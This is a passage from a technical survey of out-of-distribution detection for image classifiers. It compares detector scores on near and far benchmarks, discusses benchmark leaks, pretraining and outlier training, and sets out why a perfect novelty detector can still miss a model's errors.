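The larger near set, SSB-hard, has 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K, the bigger collection that includes the 1,000 training classes. Both groups of images come from the same source, so a detector can't get a good score just by detecting a different style of picture. The other near set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, took most of these classes from photographs on the nature website iNaturalist and the rest from collections of dishes, places, nursing-home objects and other things. They checked every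 image themselves to make sure none showed an ImageNet class.

The far sets are Textures, a varied collection called OpenImage-O, and another selection of photographs from iNaturalist, which also supplies more than half of the classes in one near set. The same website can supply both because the benchmark sorts its ImageNet sets by how difficult they are for detectors, not by content, so a person may not find the "near" images similar to the training classes.

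Detectors have improved much more on the far sets than on the near ones. With ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the softmax score had an AUROC of 0.760 on near sets and 0.852 on far sets. ASH, which trims and rescales the network's activations before computing a score, raised these to 0.782 and 0.957. Zhang and colleagues suspect that far sets saw larger gains partly because researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on them.

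These scores also come from tests in which the familiar images are clean. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the same 1,000 classes to the familiar side, the softmax score's near-OOD AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.608. Most other detectors lost more than 0.10 because they tended to flag altered pictures of known things. Zhang and colleagues see this as a fault. But the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.2% to 54.4% on the enlarged set, so it was wrong much more often on the altered pictures. The benchmark counts a warning on one of these pictures as a mistake, but the warning may still be useful to the person reading the label.

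### Results from 2026

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, tested 18 detectors with several image networks. With ViT-B/16, a transformer trained on ImageNet, the softmax score had an AUROC of 0.735 on near images and 0.860 on far images. Performance depended heavily on the network. ASH, one of the best detectors on ResNet-50, was barely better than guessing on ViT-B/16, with an AUROC of 0.532 on near images and 0.516 on far images. A developer who picks a detector from a published ranking therefore needs to check that the ranking used the network they are using.

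They propose PLUS, an extra signal added to an existing detector. They observe that far images mostly fail to activate the features typical of the predicted class, while near images activate them about as strongly as real members of the class do. A score that measures general oddness will therefore miss near images. PLUS instead checks for small deviations within the features that matter most to the predicted class.

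To find those features, Shin and Kim train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each feature vector from a few directions chosen out of 6,144. For every class they keep the 16 directions that are most active in its training images. When a new image arrives, they compute its Mahalanobis distance z from the average of its predicted class, using only those 16 directions and that class's own covariance. They then put z and the original detector's score on the same scale, in standard deviations from the average familiar image, and add them:

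$$S(x) = c_{\text{detector}}(x) + 0.5\,c_z(x)$$

An image that is one standard deviation above average on the softmax score and three above on z gets a combined score of 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The original detector alone would have given it an unremarkable score.

PLUS raised the softmax score's near AUROC from 0.735 to 0.781 and its far AUROC from 0.860 to 0.884. Near AUROC improved in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven networks. Detectors that had done badly gained the most, while the strong ones gained between one and two points with ViT-B/16. The class-specific directions were essential, because 16 random directions per class gave no improvement over a good Mahalanobis detector. On texture pictures, half of the detectors got slightly worse with ViT-B/16.

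### How much pretraining has helped

CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, which probably include many of the things that ImageNet leaves out. It turns images and texts into vectors, and its training made the vectors of matching images and texts point in similar directions. A program can then classify a photograph by comparing the photograph's vector with those of the class names.

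Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, built a detector called InterNeg on CLIP. Like several earlier methods, it compares the photograph with the 1,000 class names and also with words for other things:

$$F(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{class names}} e^{\cos(h,\,e_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{\text{class names}} e^{\cos(h,\,e_i)/\tau} + \sum_{\text{other words}} e^{\cos(h,\,e_j)/\tau}}$$

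Here h is the image's vector, each e is the vector of a text, and τ is a constant. A low F means the other words fit comparatively well, so the detector flags the image.

The other words are hard to choose. Earlier methods picked words far from the class names, but CLIP was trained only to compare images with texts, so a word can be far from every class name and still be close to a photograph of one of the classes. In one case, a photograph of a triceratops matched "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than its own label. Xu and colleagues instead average the vectors of 16 training photographs per class, and keep a word only if it is farther from each average than that class's own name is. From the words that pass, they choose the 2,000 with the largest total margin. InterNeg also adapts during use by converting images that it confidently rejects into new text vectors and adding them to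 the list.

| Detector and network | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ViT-B/16 | 0.735 | 0.860 |
| Softmax with PLUS, ViT-B/16 | 0.781 | 0.884 |
| Refined Mahalanobis (RMDS) with PLUS, ViT-B/16 | 0.815 | 0.924 |
| Softmax-style score (MCM), CLIP | 0.601 | 0.848 |
| InterNeg, CLIP | 0.822 | 0.967 |
| ASH, ResNet-50 trained with altered images (2023) | 0.822 | 0.961 |

The version of CLIP in the table uses the same ViT-B/16 design as the ImageNet classifier, so the comparison is fairly direct. With a simple score, CLIP does worse than the ordinary classifier on near images, with an AUROC of 0.601 against 0.735, though it doesn't need ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled training images. With InterNeg, CLIP beats the best ViT-B/16 combination in the table by less than one point of AUROC on near images and about four points on far images.

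A ResNet-50 without CLIP's pretraining had already matched InterNeg's near score in 2023. HyperAI's leaderboard *Out Of Distribution Detection On Near Ood* lists a higher score, 0.840, for a ResNet-50 with ISH, a 2024 training method. So the strongest near results from 2023 to 2026 lie between about 0.81 and 0.84, with or without pretraining on captions.

Other kinds of pretraining may help more. Zhang and colleagues also tried DINOv2, which learned from a large collection of images without labels or captions, and trained a linear classifier on its features. The resulting model beat a fully supervised network of the same design in every comparison, on both near and far images. In the same early test, their results for CLIP on near images were inconclusive.

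Pretraining also changes what "unfamiliar" means. A bird that is not in ImageNet may well appear, correctly named, in CLIP's training data. The detector then has to detect that the bird is not on the program's list of labels, and what CLIP learned about the bird helps only if one of the other words describes it.

### Training on invented look-alikes

Another approach is to train the network on examples of near OOD inputs. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-100, training with real outliers raised near AUROC from 0.803 for the softmax baseline to 0.883, by far the best result. They point out that the outliers resembled one of the near test sets. On far images, which did not resemble the outliers, the method did worse than several detectors trained without outliers. A developer who doesn't know what users will upload can't count on having training outliers that resemble it.

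Some researchers generate images that resemble the training classes but don't belong to them. In *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) start with a photograph from a training class, such as a panda among bamboo, and have a language model list the other things in it. Guided by a detector's score, a diffusion model then gradually paints over the panda with bamboo, leaves or a railing until the image lies near the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar. They fine-tune CLIP on these images, since it otherwise tends to match images near this boundary with one of the known labels.

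Wang and colleagues use feature vectors instead of pictures, blending those of two different classes. They treat the blend as unfamiliar and train a small additional part of the network to predict shorter feature vectors for blends than for real images. In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, their method outperformed detectors that work on an already trained classifier. Both techniques rely on a guess about what near inputs look like, and a new bird species may not resemble a mixture of two known species or a picture with the panda removed.

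### What the scores mean in warnings

Suppose a photo program handles 1,000 images, of which 950 are familiar and 50 come from unseen near classes. We can use the published FPR95 figures to work out how many warnings it would show, but the two 2026 papers use different definitions of FPR95. Xu and colleagues set the threshold to pass 95% of familiar images. OpenOOD sets it to catch 95% of unfamiliar images, so its FPR95 is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged. Shin and Kim build on OpenOOD's code, so their figures almost certainly use the second definition.

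On near images, Shin and Kim report an FPR95 of 81.9% for the softmax score with ViT-B/16, which falls to 68.8% when they add PLUS. On far images, the figures are 51.7% and 43.9%. InterNeg's FPR95 is 60.9% on NINCO and 70.0% on SSB-hard.

| Detector and unfamiliar images | Threshold set to | Unfamiliar images caught, of 50 | False flags, of 950 | Share of warnings on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
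| Softmax, near sets | catch 95% of unfamiliar | 48 | 778 | 6% |
| Softmax with PLUS, near sets | catch 95% of unfamiliar | 48 | 654 | 7% |
| InterNeg, SSB-hard | pass 95% of familiar | 15 | 48 | 24% |
| InterNeg, NINCO | pass 95% of familiar | 20 | 48 | 29% |
| InterNeg, iNaturalist (far) | pass 95% of familiar | 50 | 48 | 51% |

To catch nearly all of the near images, the softmax detector has to put a warning on more than 800 of the 1,000 answers. Unfamiliar images make up 5% of all inputs and 6% of those with warnings, so a warning only slightly raises the chance that an image is unfamiliar. The other threshold produces a tolerable number of warnings but misses most of the unfamiliar images.

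To compare the detectors at the same threshold, we can estimate how many near images the softmax score would catch if it passed 95% of familiar ones. Assume that familiar and unfamiliar scores follow bell curves of equal width, with centres δ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{share caught} = \Phi(\delta - 1.645)$$

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. An AUROC of 0.735 gives δ = 0.89, which means that the detector would catch about 22% of near images, or 11 of the 50. With PLUS the estimate is 15. The assumption seems reasonable for a rough figure, since the same formula predicts 20 or 21 for InterNeg on NINCO, where the measured rate gives 20. To catch 45 of the 50 with only 48 false flags, a detector would need an AUROC of about 0.98.

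The InterNeg counts may be optimistic for a program like this. InterNeg collects rejected images as it runs, and the benchmark gives it thousands of unfamiliar images to learn from, whereas only 50 in every 1,000 images in this program are unfamiliar. InterNeg outperformed the closest competing method at every ratio Xu and colleagues tested, from 100 unfamiliar images per familiar one to 1,000 familiar images per unfamiliar one, but the unfamiliar images in that experiment were scenes, which are much easier to detect than look-alikes.

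The warnings look somewhat better when judged by lift, because some false flags fall on answers that are wrong anyway. ViT-B/16 mislabels about 19% of familiar ImageNet photographs, and every label it gives to an unseen class is wrong, so roughly 229 of the 1,000 answers are errors. If its warnings came from a detector as good as InterNeg on NINCO, and right and wrong answers were equally likely to be falsely flagged, about 29 of the 67 warnings would be on wrong answers. The error rate would be 43% among flagged answers, compared with 23% overall, which is a lift of 1.9. The same calculation for the softmax detector, with its 825 warnings, gives a lift of 1.03. This figure is probably too low, since the softmax score also tends to flag familiar images that the classifier gets wrong.

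### A benchmark that reversed the result

A poor score on classes that resemble the training classes can also come from a mistake in the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector for scanned documents with an AUROC of 0.326, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test used memos as the unfamiliar class because they resemble other office documents. But the classifier had been trained on memos, and the data that defined "familiar" for the detector also included them. The detector correctly rated memos as familiar, and the test counted those ratings as errors.

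Balachandran then removed the memos and retrained the classifier five times, and the average AUROC rose to 0.911. A plain Mahalanobis detector improved from 0.555 to 0.937 on the same documents, so the error had affected more than one method. Leaving each of three other document classes out of training in turn gave AUROCs between 0.818 and 0.891.

The mistake can be detected. A network trained on memos separates them very well from other documents, so a simple classifier given the labels can pick them out perfectly from the network's responses. A detector without labels can't do this, because the training data that defines normal includes memos. Balachandran's test therefore flags a test set when the labelled classifier has an AUROC of at least 0.95 and the best unlabelled detector stays below 0.65. It flagged 18 of 20 deliberately leaked test sets and 1 of 32 clean ones.

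Balachandran then applied it to 24 standard pairings of familiar and unfamiliar image sets, and it flagged one, a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10. He attributes this to the difficulty of that pairing, since CIFAR-100's narrow categories cover much of what CIFAR-10 shows, and concludes that the standard pairings are free of the leak. All of the classifiers were trained on one of the two CIFAR sets, so the audit did not check SSB-hard or NINCO. A score below 0.5 is a good reason to inspect a benchmark, but it doesn't prove a leak. For example, the detectors for the surgical instrument classifier described earlier ranked robotic tools as familiar, although the classifier had never trained on them.

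Other mistakes affect the test images. Bitterwolf and colleagues sampled 400 images from each of eleven test sets of unfamiliar images, and only 2,715 of the 4,400 remained after cleaning. According to Balachandran's summary of their work, more than half of the images in some popular sets contained objects from the familiar classes. A detector that correctly accepts such an image gets a lower score. Errors can also raise scores. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that in the first version of OpenOOD, some classes appeared both in the outliers available for training and in the test, so detecting new classes became ordinary classification.

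### Plausible and absurd labels

Near images probably matter more to users than their share of a benchmark suggests. Almost anyone will ignore a plant app's answer if it calls a brick wall a fern, but if it gives an unlisted fern the name of a similar one, the user may be unable to tell, since they opened the app because they couldn't identify the plant. This argument rests on common sense, as the papers on near OOD discussed here measured detectors and did not test whether people notice plausible errors less often than absurd ones.

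Suppose a program mislabels 50 near and 50 far images, and users notice 90% of the far errors but only 20% of the near ones. Without warnings, they miss 5 far errors and 40 near ones. InterNeg flags 35% of near images and 83% of far ones, averaged over its near and far test sets. If its flags are unrelated to what users notice, and every warned user rejects the label, the warnings catch about 4 of the missed far errors and 14 of the missed near ones. Most of the benefit comes from near images, even though the detector is much worse on them. Neither the users nor the detector catch the remaining 26 near errors.

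The assumption that flags and users' judgement are unrelated is doubtful. If an unlisted fern is nearly identical to a listed one, the detector is likely to miss it and the user is likely to accept the wrong name, so the warnings would prevent fewer than 14 of the near errors. The harm from the remaining errors depends on the task. Confusing two garden ferns does little harm, but a poisonous mushroom can look just as similar to an edible one, and someone who confuses them could be poisoned.

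## A classifier of planes, cats and trucks that is shown dogs

A detector can miss an unfamiliar object that resembles a training class because the underlying network never learned the features that distinguish them. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a small experiment. They trained a ResNet-18, a modest image network, on three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of new images from these classes correctly. Then they showed it images of dogs and scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. When they plotted the features along the two directions of greatest variation, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats.

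If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier estimate, a threshold that passes 95% of familiar images would flag only 6% or 7% of the dogs. If 100 of 1,000 uploads were dogs, a program would show about 52 warnings, 45 of them on planes, cats and trucks.

### Why the network had no reason to tell dogs from cats

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce a loss L, usually −log p(y | x), where y is the correct label. How strongly an image pushes on the logit z of a class c is given by the derivative

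$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p(c \mid x) - \mathbb{1}[c = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Once the network gives a cat picture a 99% probability of being a cat, the derivative for that class is only −0.01, and the picture hardly changes the weights any more. Fur and ears may be enough to get there, since planes and trucks have neither. The shape of the muzzle would separate cats from dogs, but with no dogs in the training set, a feature that records it would reduce the loss by almost nothing.

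A network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes can tell cats from dogs in most images, so the pictures usually contain enough information to distinguish the two.

If a dog and a cat produce the same features, every score computed from those features is the same for both. A better distance measure can't separate them, and neither can the softmax score, because the network computes its logits from the features. Li and colleagues also trained LeNet-5, a much smaller network, on cars and trucks only. It labelled dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

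Both experiments illustrate the earlier argument that neither kind of score measures novelty itself. Detectors can work because unfamiliar inputs often produce unusual features and uncertain labels, but training does not guarantee that they will.

### What an oracle can find in the features

Li and colleagues then measured how much this matters for networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. No function of the features has a higher AUROC than the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar density discussed earlier, and an experimenter with labelled unfamiliar images can approximate that ratio. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate familiar from unfamiliar features, and tested it on held-out images. They treat one minus its AUROC as irreducible error, caused by unfamiliar images whose features are indistinguishable from familiar ones.

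They did this for two ResNets and two vision transformers, with three unfamiliar image sets: Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD. ImageNet-OOD contains images from ImageNet-21K that show none of the 1,000 classes. On the harder sets, even the oracle couldn't separate the two groups cleanly.

The Mahalanobis detector did worse than the oracle, largely because it includes features that don't help distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Suppose a network has 500 independent features, and unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones in only two of them, by three standard deviations each. The squared distance, which sums the squared deviations in all 500 features, averages 500 for familiar images and 518 for unfamiliar ones. But its standard deviation across images is about 32, so the AUROC is only about 0.65. A distance computed from the two informative features alone would have an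 AUROC of 0.99.

To estimate this loss on real networks, Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the familiar and unfamiliar features together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best detection. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the transformers it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the method needs the unfamiliar images in advance, and the choice of directions doesn't transfer to other unfamiliar datasets. The 32 directions that helped a small transformer detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist.

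Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, give a reason to read the oracle's score with care. They fitted a similar linear classifier to the features of 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. They tested it first on new images from the unfamiliar set used to fit it, then on a set it had never seen. For comparison, they used a distance-based score that needs no unfamiliar images.

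| Score | AUROC, ImageNet | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance-based, no unfamiliar images used | 0.891 | 0.808 |
| Linear fit, tested on the same unfamiliar set | 0.989 | 0.945 |
| Linear fit, tested on a new unfamiliar set | 0.917 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, only about a quarter of the fitted classifier's advantage remained when the data set changed, and on CIFAR-100 fitting made detection worse. The classifier had mostly learned to recognise one particular collection of images. Much of the gap between ordinary detectors and the oracle therefore comes from not knowing which inputs will arrive, which a better formula can't fix.

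The oracle isn't a strict upper limit either, because it is linear. If familiar features cluster around 0 and unfamiliar ones around −5 and +5, a single cut can't fully separate them, but distance from 0 can. With hundreds of features, this probably matters little. When Lee and Kang replaced the linear fit on ImageNet with a small neural network, the AUROC on the same unfamiliar set rose only from 0.989 to 0.991.

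### Ambiguous photographs and confident mistakes

Confidence-based scores can also flag familiar images that fit several labels. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, all of them ImageNet classes. If the softmax gives them 40%, 30% and 30%, the maximum is low enough to raise a flag, even though the image is familiar. Li and colleagues used human annotations to select such photographs from ImageNet and compared them with ImageNet-OOD. Confidence-based scores separated the two sets with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Many warnings on such photographs would be unnecessary, because the predicted label would describe something in the image.

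Detectors can also miss unfamiliar images. On the "striped" pictures in Textures, every confidence-based score tested did about as well as guessing, because the networks were as confident about these pictures as about familiar ones. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar sets, the softmax score had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, meaning about two thirds of the unfamiliar images went unflagged. Three other scores computed from the logits also averaged more than 60%.

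### Training with outliers

If the network lacks a reason to learn what makes unfamiliar images different, one can try to give it one. Outlier exposure adds a collection of unfamiliar images to the training and rewards the network for being undecided about them:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p(c \mid x)\right]$$

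K is the number of classes, and α sets the weight of the second term, which is smallest when every class gets probability 1/K. For planes, cats and trucks, the network would learn to give each class a probability of one third when shown an outlier.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in this way, with photographs from 597 other classes as outliers. It became better at detecting most of the new-class test sets, though not handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. Its accuracy fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and fell further under covariate shift, by more than 10% on blurred, noisy or newly collected pictures of the same classes. A user would get better warnings about unfamiliar objects but more wrong answers about familiar ones. Li and colleagues therefore want developers to decide first whether they need a model that stays accurate under a shift or one that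 detects it.

A more direct method adds an extra class for everything else. Li and colleagues call this the most natural remedy, because the network then has a correct answer for an unfamiliar input. They tried it with a classifier of keyboards and porcupines whose extra class contained cups and skyscrapers. The classifier put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

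*AP-OOD* (2026) presents a detector that can use outliers, but concedes that fully representative ones are hard to find in practice. Lee and Kang's results support this concern, with one exception. Choosing a single constant on a designated set of unfamiliar images did no harm on new sets, so a developer can safely use outliers for that purpose.

### Disagreement between models

Another idea is to measure how much the network's answer depends on accidents of training. A developer can train several networks from different starting points, or use Bayesian methods to approximate the whole range of weights that fit the data. The uncertainty of the averaged prediction then splits into two parts:

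$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta)$$

H is entropy and θ stands for the weights. The first term on the right, aleatoric uncertainty, measures the uncertainty within each network's prediction. The second, epistemic uncertainty, measures the disagreement between networks. If two networks both give "cat" and "truck" 50% each, the total is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives "cat" 100% and the other gives "truck" 100%, the average is again 50% each, but the whole bit is epistemic. Networks should agree where there are many training examples and diverge elsewhere, so disagreement seems like a natural sign of novelty.

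Li and colleagues object that the epistemic term still measures disagreement about the label. With unlimited data on planes, cats and trucks, only one setting of the weights would remain plausible, so the term would vanish for every input, even though dogs would be as unfamiliar as before. They tested this with a linear layer on top of ResNet-18 features, trained to recognise planes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached the performance of a single ordinary model.

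The experiment is a favourable case for their argument. Enough data will determine the weights of a linear layer, but a deep network can fit the same training images in many ways that classify dogs differently. An ensemble of deep networks could therefore keep disagreeing about dogs however many cat images it was trained on. That disagreement would still be an unreliable signal, because training on the same task and data pushes all the networks towards treating anything furry as a cat.

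### Combined scores and better distances

Combining feature-based and confidence-based scores, so that each might compensate for the other's errors, has had mixed results. Li and colleagues put the Mahalanobis and softmax scores on a common scale and added them. The sum was better than either score on Textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, which combines features and logits in a more elaborate way, was just as inconsistent. Shin and Kim's PLUS, described earlier, helped more consistently, but both parts of any such score fail when a dog and a cat have the same features.

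The distance itself can also be improved. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that it works well on some networks and badly on others of similar accuracy. In the bad cases, the length of the feature vector varied far more than a bell curve would predict, and images with short vectors got small distances whether they were familiar or not. Pictures of a single colour activate the network weakly, so their vectors are short and they often pass unflagged. Müller and Hein rescale every feature vector to length one before computing the distance. This improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet networks, and the best of them had an FPR95 of 18.4% on NINCO.

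Relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to discount irrelevant features by subtracting the distance to the average of all training images. Li and colleagues found that it made little difference for transformers on ImageNet-OOD. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) reports consistent gains on NINCO, with the largest for networks not fine-tuned on ImageNet. Neither correction needs unfamiliar images, so part of the detectors' error can be reduced without them. The gains depend on the network, however. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detectors on 56 models and finds that many detectors get worse when the classifier's training departs from the standard recipe.

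### Larger networks and broader pretraining

Training on many kinds of images can teach a network to represent differences that a three-class task would ignore. Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally helps, and they tested how much it helps in 12 networks. Even for the largest, the ViT-G/14 version of DINOv2, the oracle had an irreducible error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle on every network. Li and colleagues conclude that networks acquire the missing features "at an extremely slow rate" as they grow.

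*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to newer networks and a harder test. Its data set contains 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that annotators had wrongly assigned to one of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, labelled as an electric ray. The table gives the FPR95 of the best of 21 detectors for each network.

| Network | Parameters | Trained with ImageNet-21K labels | FPR95, ImageNet-OOD | FPR95, Fi-ImageNet-1k |
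|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | no | 64.1% | 80.2% |
| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | no | 40.7% | 68.7% |
| DINOv3-7B | 6.7 billion | no | 38.4% | 64.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | yes | 33.5% | 69.0% |
| EVA02-L | 305 million | yes | 18.8% | 65.0% |

On ImageNet-OOD, the small ViT-B/16 beats a network 77 times its size. ImageNet-OOD comes from ImageNet-21K, so the networks in the last two rows had probably been trained to label many of the "unfamiliar" things. Li and colleagues noticed the same jump and regard it as a special case. On Fi-ImageNet-1k the advantage mostly disappears, and about two thirds of the images go unflagged whichever large network the developer chooses.

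Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) provide the best evidence in favour of scale in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They used DINOv3 without fine-tuning it on the familiar images, and computed a plain Mahalanobis distance to the average of all familiar features, without class labels. From the smallest to the largest of three versions of DINOv3, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 rose from 0.864 to 0.970. With 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar set, it rose from 0.700 to 0.908 on NINCO and from 0.714 to 0.865 on SSB-hard. On the largest version, a more complicated detector performed almost the same.

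These gains are large, and the problem with the dogs does not arise, because the features no longer come from a network that learned only the familiar classes. A developer could leave the classifier unchanged and attach the detector to a second, broadly trained network. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.908 means that a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of familiar images would catch about 59% of NINCO images and give no warning for the other 41%. The smallest version would catch about 18%.

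Rozumnyi and colleagues also have evidence about what limits the large networks. They used SigLIP2, which, like CLIP, was trained on images and captions and can compare a photograph with the names of things outside the 1,000 classes. Without such names, its best FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k was 71.8%. Names of about 20 similar things per class, suggested by a language model, lowered it to 51.3%, and the true names of the unfamiliar objects lowered it to 6.0%. The features contained nearly everything needed to detect the fish, provided that someone had listed its name. This is the problem of irrelevant features again, in a network far larger than those Li and colleagues used to identify it.

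### Better than chance

Li and colleagues call the whole approach misspecified, "with no easy fix", but a detector can measure the wrong quantity and still be useful. As a rough check, suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs are unfamiliar, and the classifier mislabels all of them and 20% of the rest. At the average FPR95 in their paper, 66.5%, the softmax score would flag about 34 unfamiliar photographs and 45 familiar ones. If the false flags fell evenly on right and wrong answers, about 43 of the 79 warnings would be on errors. That is 54%, or 1.9 times the overall error rate of 28%. The argument about dogs shows that no such detector is guaranteed to notice every kind of unfamiliar input, and how often it fails depends on which inputs it receives.

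Some poor scores also come from flawed tests, as with the memos in Balachandran's document benchmark. He presents that finding as complementary to the critique, since a benchmark error can be removed, unlike a missing feature. His corrected tests partly support Li and colleagues. In 19 settings without the error, a classifier with access to labelled unfamiliar examples reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without those examples matched its performance. When a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware was left out of a text classifier's training, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the classifier with labelled examples scored 0.88.

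Detectors may not do better than chance on data other than photographs. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict a property of a crystal, such as its refractive index, from its atoms. They left out one group of materials at a time, such as all carbides or all cubic crystals, which gave 264 combinations of property, network and group. The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.531. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples averaged only 0.543, although it came close to 1 in a few cases. Most of these networks, which had learned to output a single number, had the same problem as the one that was shown dogs.

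The flags in these tests were slightly more informative about error than about novelty. Withholding the most strongly flagged predictions removed large errors more often than withholding predictions at random. Depending on the detector, this achieved between 14% and 37% of what a perfect ranking of the errors would have. In 111 of the 264 combinations, the network's average error was no larger on the unfamiliar materials than on the familiar ones, so even a perfect novelty detector would have flagged predictions that were, on average, no worse than the rest.

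## A perfect novelty detector that still misses errors

Suppose better features solved the problem with the dogs, and a detector flagged every unfamiliar input and no familiar one. It would fully meet the first condition for a useful warning, but it might still fail the second, because it could miss many of the model's errors or flag many correct answers. Guérin and colleagues measured this hypothetical case.

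An experimenter can make this measurement without building a perfect detector, because they know which collection each test image came from. A short program can flag every image from the unfamiliar collection and pass the rest. The experimenter then compares the flags with the network's right and wrong answers.

### Model scope

Let f(x) be the model's answer to an input x, Ω(x) the correct answer, and 𝒳 the set of all inputs. The model scope is the set of inputs that the model answers correctly:

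$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Guérin and colleagues call a program that rejects unsafe answers a monitor. An ideal monitor flags an input exactly when it lies outside the model scope, while an ideal novelty detector flags an input when it lies outside the training distribution. Retraining the network can change which inputs the ideal monitor flags, but not which inputs the ideal novelty detector flags.

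The two detectors give different results on two kinds of input. A model may answer an unfamiliar input correctly, as when it recognises a cat in a badly overexposed photograph, and the novelty detector then triggers a needless warning. The novelty detector also gives no warning when the model answers a familiar input wrongly. Guérin and colleagues consider this second case more dangerous in safety-critical systems.

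Recent work on landing aircraft has adapted the definition. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) counts an input as in scope if the model is acceptably accurate on it, which suits outputs, such as positions, that are rarely exactly right. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead checks whether the network's internal features include those its prediction relies on. A program can run this check during use, when nobody knows the correct answer, but an input that passes may still get a wrong answer.

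### No natural line between familiar and unfamiliar

Anyone with labelled images can work out which ones lie in a model's scope, but deciding which ones are familiar is harder. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs, a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4.

Nothing in this series marks the point where the photographs become unfamiliar. At a brightness factor of 2 they already look different, but the network still labels four out of five correctly. Individual images don't always follow the averages, since the network recognised one cat even at a factor of 4 and mislabelled one frog at its original brightness. Some of the brightest pictures are so washed out that Guérin and colleagues ask whether an image labelled "dog" still shows a dog.

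A developer could call a set of images unfamiliar when the model's accuracy on it drops below a chosen level. This rule is clear, but it depends on the model and applies only to whole sets, so a user can't use it to judge whether a single photograph is unfamiliar.

### Errors caught and correct answers flagged

In their main experiment, Guérin and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the SVHN house numbers as familiar sets and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained the familiar test images after brightening, blurring or pixelation, and three contained those images after adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to make a network fail. They tested a DenseNet and a ResNet on all 27 pairings, for a total of 54 scenarios.

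They judged the simulated perfect detector by its recall, the share of the model's errors that it flags, and its precision, the share of its flags that fall on errors. When inputs came from new classes, precision was always 1, since every answer to such an input is wrong. Median recall was below 0.93, so in a typical scenario more than 7% of the errors went unflagged. Recall was lower for covariate shift and adversarial attacks, and precision also dropped because the networks answered many of the altered images correctly.

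The brightness series shows how this happens. Suppose a test contains 1,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, of which the network gets 63 wrong, and 1,000 unfamiliar images, and the detector flags exactly the unfamiliar ones:

| Unfamiliar images | Errors on them | Share of all errors caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness factor 2 | 196 | 76% | 804 |
| Brightness factor 3 | 448 | 88% | 552 |
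| Brightness factor 4 | 621 | 91% | 379 |
| New classes | 1,000 | 94% | 0 |

The shares of missed errors and needless warnings are both highest when the change is mildest. At a factor of 2, the detector misses a quarter of the errors, and four out of five warnings are needless.

### How much depends on the mix of inputs

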